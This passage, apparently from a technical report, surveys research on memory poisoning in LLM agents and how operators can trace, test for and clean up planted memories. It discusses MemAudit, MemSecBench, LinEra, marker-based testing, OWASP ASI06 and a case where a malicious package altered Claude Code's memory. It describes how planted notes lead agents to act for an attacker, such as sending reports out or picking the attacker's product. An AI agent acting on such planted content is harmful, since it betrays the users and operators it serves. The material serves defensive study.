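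Any fixed retention period for records of a memory's origin will be too short for some attacks, because the memory can outlast it. Amazon's service, for example, can keep session summaries for a year. A better rule is to keep the records for as long as the memory or anything derived from it exists, and then long enough afterward for slow investigations.

The storage required depends mainly on whether the system saves the same text repeatedly. Suppose that each day an organisation's agents receive 500 external items, averaging 20 kilobytes each, and run 1,000 sessions. Each session loads eight stored items and makes 20 model calls, each with 100 kilobytes of context.

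| What the system saves | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Every external item, once | 10 MB | 3.7 GB |
| A 100-byte reference to each loaded item | 0.8 MB | 0.3 GB |
| The full context of every model call | 2 GB | 730 GB |

These figures are invented, but based on them it seems practical for the organisation to keep each item once and refer to it by identifier and version.

Privacy is the harder problem because the log would hold copies of people's emails and documents, including material they later asked the agent to forget. Deleted text can also survive in logs that the operator doesn't know about. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) found that the memory system Mem0 copies the text of deleted memories into a history table.

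An operator could keep the links between records long after deleting their text. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a record of dependencies doesn't need to include deleted source text. In the health check, the links would still lead to the email's identifier, and the owner might still have the email in their inbox. If not, the investigator could identify the message responsible but not read it.

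### MemAudit

Matching an address is easy, but a planted review that persuades an agent to choose the wrong supplier may leave no matching text. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, test for influence directly by removing memories and running the agent again. Their method starts after someone has noticed harmful behaviour:

1. Collect the harmful events, each with its request, its output and the memories that the agent loaded.
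2. For each loaded memory, remove it from the store, repeat the retrieval and run the agent again. The memory's causal score is the harm in the original output minus the harm in the new one. Harm is either 0 or 1, so a memory scores 1 if removing it stops the harm.
3. Compare memories across the whole store. A memory gets a high anomaly score if it contradicts others on similar subjects.
4. Rescale both scores and combine them, with a weight of 0.6 on the causal score and 0.4 on the anomaly score.
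5. Delete the memories that rank highest.

The researchers tested this against an attack in which an ordinary user plants records by asking the agent questions. One version made the agent answer multiple-choice questions incorrectly, and the other made a shopping agent buy the attacker's chosen product. The table shows attack success rates before and after deletion, with random deletion of the same number of memories for comparison.

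| Task and model | Before | Random deletion | MemAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 49.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 87.3% | 0.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0% | 82.2% | 0.0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0% | 77.7% | 0.0% |

These results are impressive but fragile. With GPT-4o on the questions, attack success was 34% when the causal weight was changed from 0.6 to 0.4, and 29% when it was changed to 0.8. The headline figures use the best of the four weights tested, and an operator investigating a new attack wouldn't know which weight was best. The paper also gives two results for DeepSeek on the questions, 10% in the main comparison and 0% in a later one with the same share of planted records.

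Attack success after deletion also doesn't show what share of the planted records MemAudit found or how many harmless memories it deleted, so the results don't include a detection rate or a false positive rate.

The method fails when planted records are common. On the questions, it worked when planted records made up 20% of the store, but at 25% the attack still succeeded 40–70% of the time after the clean-up. Tan and colleagues explain that planted records support one another. If two notes contain the attacker's address, removing either one leaves the other, so both get a causal score of 0. Planted notes that agree also look less anomalous. A single planted note in a large store should be easier for the causal test to identify, although the experiments didn't include planted notes that rare.

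The amount of computation depends mostly on the reruns. The question-answering agent loaded five memories at a time, so each harmful event needed at least five reruns. A shopping run could take up to 15 steps, so each rerun needs more computation. The comparison of memories runs on one consumer graphics card, but Tan and colleagues don't give a total time or price.

### Why a rerun may not settle the question

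A website's past requests should produce much the same results when WARP replays them, but a language model may respond differently to an identical context. Yun and colleagues had one incident that suited a removal test. It didn't recur in two reruns without the suspected input, but it didn't recur in two unchanged reruns either, so the test couldn't show whether the input had caused it. The researchers had used settings that reduce randomness, but these don't guarantee identical output from a provider-hosted model.

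Repeating the test helps. Suppose the agent creates the harmful job in 60% of runs when the note is present. One clean rerun without the note means little, because 40% of runs would be clean anyway. The chance of four clean reruns in a row would be

0.4⁴ ≈ 2.6%

Testing eight loaded items this way would take 32 reruns, and more if the action depended on several items together. The investigator also needs the same model version, which the provider may have withdrawn. The reruns need simulated tools so that they don't create more jobs.

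Replay can be efficient when the model's output is repeatable. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) describes a method that keeps the unaffected part of an agent's work and recomputes the rest. It reports processing 133 tokens, compared with 1,235 for a full reset. The survey of memory security points out that this method assumes fixed randomness and a system that can replay its own execution.

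### What deleting one note leaves behind

Deleting the planted entry can work well if it hasn't been copied elsewhere. When Gao and colleagues deleted the planted record and repeated the request, more than 90% of the corrupted answers were corrected. But they knew which record to delete and needed to correct only one answer in each case. In the health check, deleting the note would leave the scheduled job running. Other notes, a weekly summary or a file might also contain the address.

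Research on deleting private information shows how far such copies spread. Ameur and colleagues planted secrets in long conversations, had a language model write memories from them, and deleted the original messages. Someone with access to all the stored files could still recover 70 of the 71 secrets. Encrypting each memory under its own key and destroying the keys of the deleted messages left 67 recoverable, because the model had copied the secrets into other memories.

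Asking the agent what it remembers isn't an adequate check of whether the store is clean. *MemCut* (2026) reports that deleting a disclosure reduced the agent's recall in normal use by 12 to 50 percentage points, but a reader with direct access to the surviving records could still recover 85–99% of the facts.

Marking an entry as invalid may not stop the agent from using it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems an outdated policy and its replacement. Two of the systems returned both policies, Graphiti by default and Mem0 after the researchers changed a retrieval setting. These two systems ranked the outdated policy first in every scenario, and agents then took the unsafe action in more than two-fifths of trials. An operator who quarantines a planted note should therefore check that ordinary searches no longer return it.

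Ameur and colleagues' system, LinEra, avoids the need to find every copy by encrypting each memory with a key that depends on the keys of everything in the model's context when it wrote that memory. Destroying the key to one message makes that message and all memories derived from it unreadable, including copies in backups. None of the 71 secrets could then be recovered.

The drawback is that many harmless memories become unreadable too. If a memory drew on f messages and the user deletes a random share p of all messages, the chance that the memory survives is roughly

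(1 − p)^f

If each memory draws on four messages, deleting 1% of messages should erase 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%, of memories, and the measured figure was 3.8%. When the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, each memory drew on more than 100 messages (f > 100), and the same deletion erased 73.0% of memories. The store is therefore much easier to clean when the agent writes each memory from a small amount of text. The system can rewrite the lost memories from the surviving messages, which takes one model call per affected session or window of text.

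### Asking the agent to clean up

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could repair their own memories. It has 310 cases, run with two agents, four memory systems and three language models. In each case, an agent first encountered malicious content during ordinary work. If the agent saved the content, the researchers made two copies of its memory. They used one to test whether the attack worked and the other to test whether the agent could repair the memory when given a general request that didn't identify the planted text.

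A repair counted as successful only if it removed the malicious content and kept every required harmless memory. On average, agents removed the malicious content in 86.3% of cases but kept the harmless memories in only 62.5%, so deleting too much was the more common failure. They did both in 56.1% of cases.

The next table shows the share of successful repairs with two of the models.

| Memory system | OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | Hermes, GPT-5.5 | OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hermes, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
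|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 87.5% | 51.2% | 46.3% | 37.1% |
| Mem0 | 86.0% | 62.0% | 35.1% | 31.8% |
| Mem0 with graph | 86.7% | 35.0% | 38.8% | 32.2% |
| A-MEM | 93.3% | 24.0% | 87.6% | 21.2% |

A-MEM gave the best results with OpenClaw and the worst with Hermes, so an operator can't choose a memory system without considering the agent it will run with and expect reliable repair. Each case ran once, and a language model judged most of the outcomes, agreeing with human annotators about 91% of the time.

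The repair test is also easier than a real clean-up because it starts from a copy of memory in which the attack hasn't yet taken effect. The agent therefore doesn't have to find jobs, files or later notes that the attack produced.

### Repairing later work

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts where MemSecBench stops, with a faulty memory that has already affected an agent's work. Someone else must first identify that memory. The paper's software then follows recorded dependencies forward from it, deletes it, sets aside derived memories that repeat its specific details, and reruns the affected steps needed for a correct answer.

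It keeps a step that an unaffected source also supports, but it doesn't count a user's request as support. The rule is sensible for the health check, because the owner's request is the reason the job exists but isn't evidence that the address is safe.

On 150 test cases, the method produced a correct answer 85.3% of the time and used 41.8% fewer model calls than a language model that decided what to repair, which was correct 77.3% of the time. But when the agent reused the repaired memory, the failure came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the language model. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the method rerunning less of the original work. For a stored injection, where the attacker may need to succeed only once more, the language model's repair could be the better choice despite the extra calls.

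Restoring a complete backup from before the email arrived would remove every later copy in memory, including ones the investigator hadn't found. With a dwell time of 35 days, it would also remove at least 35 days of legitimate notes. The restored memory could contain information that users had since deleted, so the system would have to apply those deletions again.

Cleaning the store cannot recover reports already sent to the attacker. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent system that can rewind to an earlier turn and restore the files it changed, but cannot undo a web request. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends stating which derived items a repair covered and which it could not reach. For the health check, the operator might state that they deleted the note and the job, checked 40 related notes, and could not recover 12 reports sent to the attacker.

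### Testing with marked items

An operator can map these paths before an attack by planting harmless items that carry a different invented reference number for each source, much as Ollmann gave each test string an identifier. The operator then searches for the numbers in memories, files, loading records and tool arguments. This search can reveal a path that stays inside the organisation, unlike a test that relies on a web address contacting the operator's server.

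*AfterDeleteBench* (2026) exposes an agent to a synthetic secret, lets the agent build memories, deletes the source and checks whether the secret is still recoverable. A matching run without the secret shows whether the agent could have guessed it. The benchmark found that secrets could survive in derived memories, even ones that didn't repeat them word for word. It tests only deletion and doesn't map which sources can influence which actions.

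A reference number also can't show whether planted text would change the agent's choices. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) tests this for groups of agents that share memory. After planting text, it asks the agents a fixed set of questions about which tool to use and counts how often they choose the risky one. It separately records whether the text is still active after a dormant period and whether it enters an agent's prompt.

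A tester would need several markers for each source because agents don't save everything. If a marker has a 10% chance of getting from the inbox to the scheduler, the chance that at least one of n markers gets through is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

It takes 29 markers to make that chance 95%. The tester should use a copy of the agent so that false reference numbers don't end up in real work. After the test, the tester can use the same markers to check whether the clean-up procedure reaches every store.

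### Comparison with OWASP's guidance

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, includes memory and context poisoning as entry ASI06 in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* (December 2025). *OWASP ASI06*, a guide from the security vendor PointGuard AI, recommends checking content before saving it, separating users' memories, scoring provenance, relying less on unverified entries over time, and having people review high-risk uses of memory.

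Provenance appears in that list, but a score is less useful to an investigator than the source. A trust score of 0.3 may keep the health-check note out of a session, but it won't show which email the note came from. The list also omits a record of which memories each session loaded, and without that record the investigator must again search thousands of items. Expiry can make an investigation harder if the system deletes a note's history along with the note, because the scheduled job may keep running after the note is gone.

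The audit rule that Li and colleagues wrote for ASI06 reports poisoning only if saved content came from an untrusted source and later either influenced the agent's reasoning or appeared in an action's arguments. To apply the rule, an operator needs more detailed records that show how the content arrived, which saved entries were derived from it, when the agent loaded those entries and what action it then took.

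*Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (OWASP, 2026), by one of the leaders of the ASI06 entry, describes a case that shows how widely an investigator may have to search. Cisco researchers found that a malicious software package could alter the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when a developer let the agent install it. The package also changed settings that applied to every project and influenced the agent's system prompt. Deleting the project would have left all of this in place. Anthropic closed that path in a later version by removing user memories from the system prompt.

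OWASP also has software for this risk, Agent Memory Guard, which can restore earlier snapshots of memory. In PurgeBench, the clean-up test that *memorywire* describes, deleting the entries that Agent Memory Guard's content detectors flagged scored 0.036, compared with 0.64 for deleting entries by source. The detectors look for signs of injection and leaked secrets, but the planted entries were plausible false statements. The result comes from the developer's own benchmark, which doesn't test restoring snapshots. Restoring one would remove the false statements if the operator knew how far back to go.
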